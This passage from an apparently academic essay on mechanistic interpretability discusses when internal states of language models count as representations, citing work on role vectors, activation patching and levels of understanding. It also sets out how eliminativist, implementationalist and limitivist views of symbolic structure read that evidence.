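This answer has a weakness as an explanation of human thought. McCoy and colleagues note that symbolic structure may emerge in language models only because symbolic systems produced their training data. If people wrote that text by combining symbols, a network's success in learning from it doesn't explain how people came to combine symbols.

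### When a state counts as a representation

Much of this evidence also depends on what researchers mean by saying that a model "represents" a role. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend separating the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state, such as a direction in the residual stream, and the content is what that state stands for. Patching is good at finding vehicles, but working out their content is harder. In the ABA task, for example, patching located the vehicles but did not show whether they stand for a variable or a position.

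*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) lists several conditions that philosophers set for a genuine representation. A state that represents X should play a causal role in the system's behaviour concerning X, and the system should use it in a way that explains the system's success. It should also be possible for the state to misrepresent X. On one account, a state acquires its function through selection, and training is a form of selection, so a state that became active for the wrong thing would be in error.

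The role vectors in Llama-3.1 70B do well on the causal conditions, since patching them changes which token the model outputs. Some of Laubrock's base models are a harder case, because a probe could read information about truth that the models didn't use in their answers. By these standards, the states may carry that information without representing truth for that task. "Represented but misread" would then describe a state that becomes a representation only once post-training teaches the model to use it.

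Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first level, a model links different descriptions of a thing through one internal feature. At the second, it tracks particular facts and how they change. At the third, it replaces memorized facts with a compact circuit that captures the principle behind them. Exoo and colleagues' adder is a small example of the third level, since it works on nearly every pair of numbers however the prompt supplies them. The opposite of the adder is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table.

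Language models seem to use mechanisms from several levels at once. On the "Dallas" prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" both through the intermediate step "Texas" and by a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz see this parallel use of mechanisms as a difference from human cognition. But people also mix memory with calculation, as when they recall 6 × 7 but work out 36 × 59, so the difference may be one of degree.

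Williams and colleagues think researchers should stop assuming that a network has one true breakdown into parts. Biologists describe an organism as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, and none of these is the only real description. On this view, it matters less that different searches return different circuits for the same task, provided each helps to predict and control the model. But accepting several levels of description doesn't settle disputes within one level. If one researcher says that a network adds a and b first and another says it adds b and c first, they can't both be right.

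### How the three positions read the evidence

Eliminativists can accept nearly all the behavioural failures. They would expect a network's accuracy to depend on which colour the examples left out if symbols were, in a phrase that McCoy and colleagues quote, "occasionally useful but often misleading". Successful edits are harder for them to explain. Moving *polite* from one noun to the other inside GPT-OSS-20B changes its output in the way that a description in terms of roles predicts. To do without roles, an eliminativist would need another description that predicts the same results.

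Implementationalists can welcome those edits, since the closer a network comes to having variables and pointers, the more it looks like an implementation of a symbol system. The failures don't trouble them much either, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never expected a network to be systematic by nature. A network that behaved systematically on a sound test but had no systematic structure inside would count against this view, but nobody has demonstrated one. Li and Webb trained an MLP, which has no attention heads, on the ABA task, and it might be a place to look because they don't know how it implements the rule.

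McCoy and colleagues read the 90.3% as support for limitivism, because the edits usually work but not always. Some of the failures may come from their formula, which only approximates the model's vectors, so the figure alone doesn't show that the model's symbols are inexact. Better evidence comes from a decoder they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS-20B's vector at the full stop. It got 71% right from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's cleaner approximations. This makes sense if the model's code is an imperfect copy of a symbolic one.

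If the limit that limitivists have in mind is network size, the compositionality gap should shrink steadily as models get larger. But Khandelwal and Pavlick found that it didn't shrink between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.
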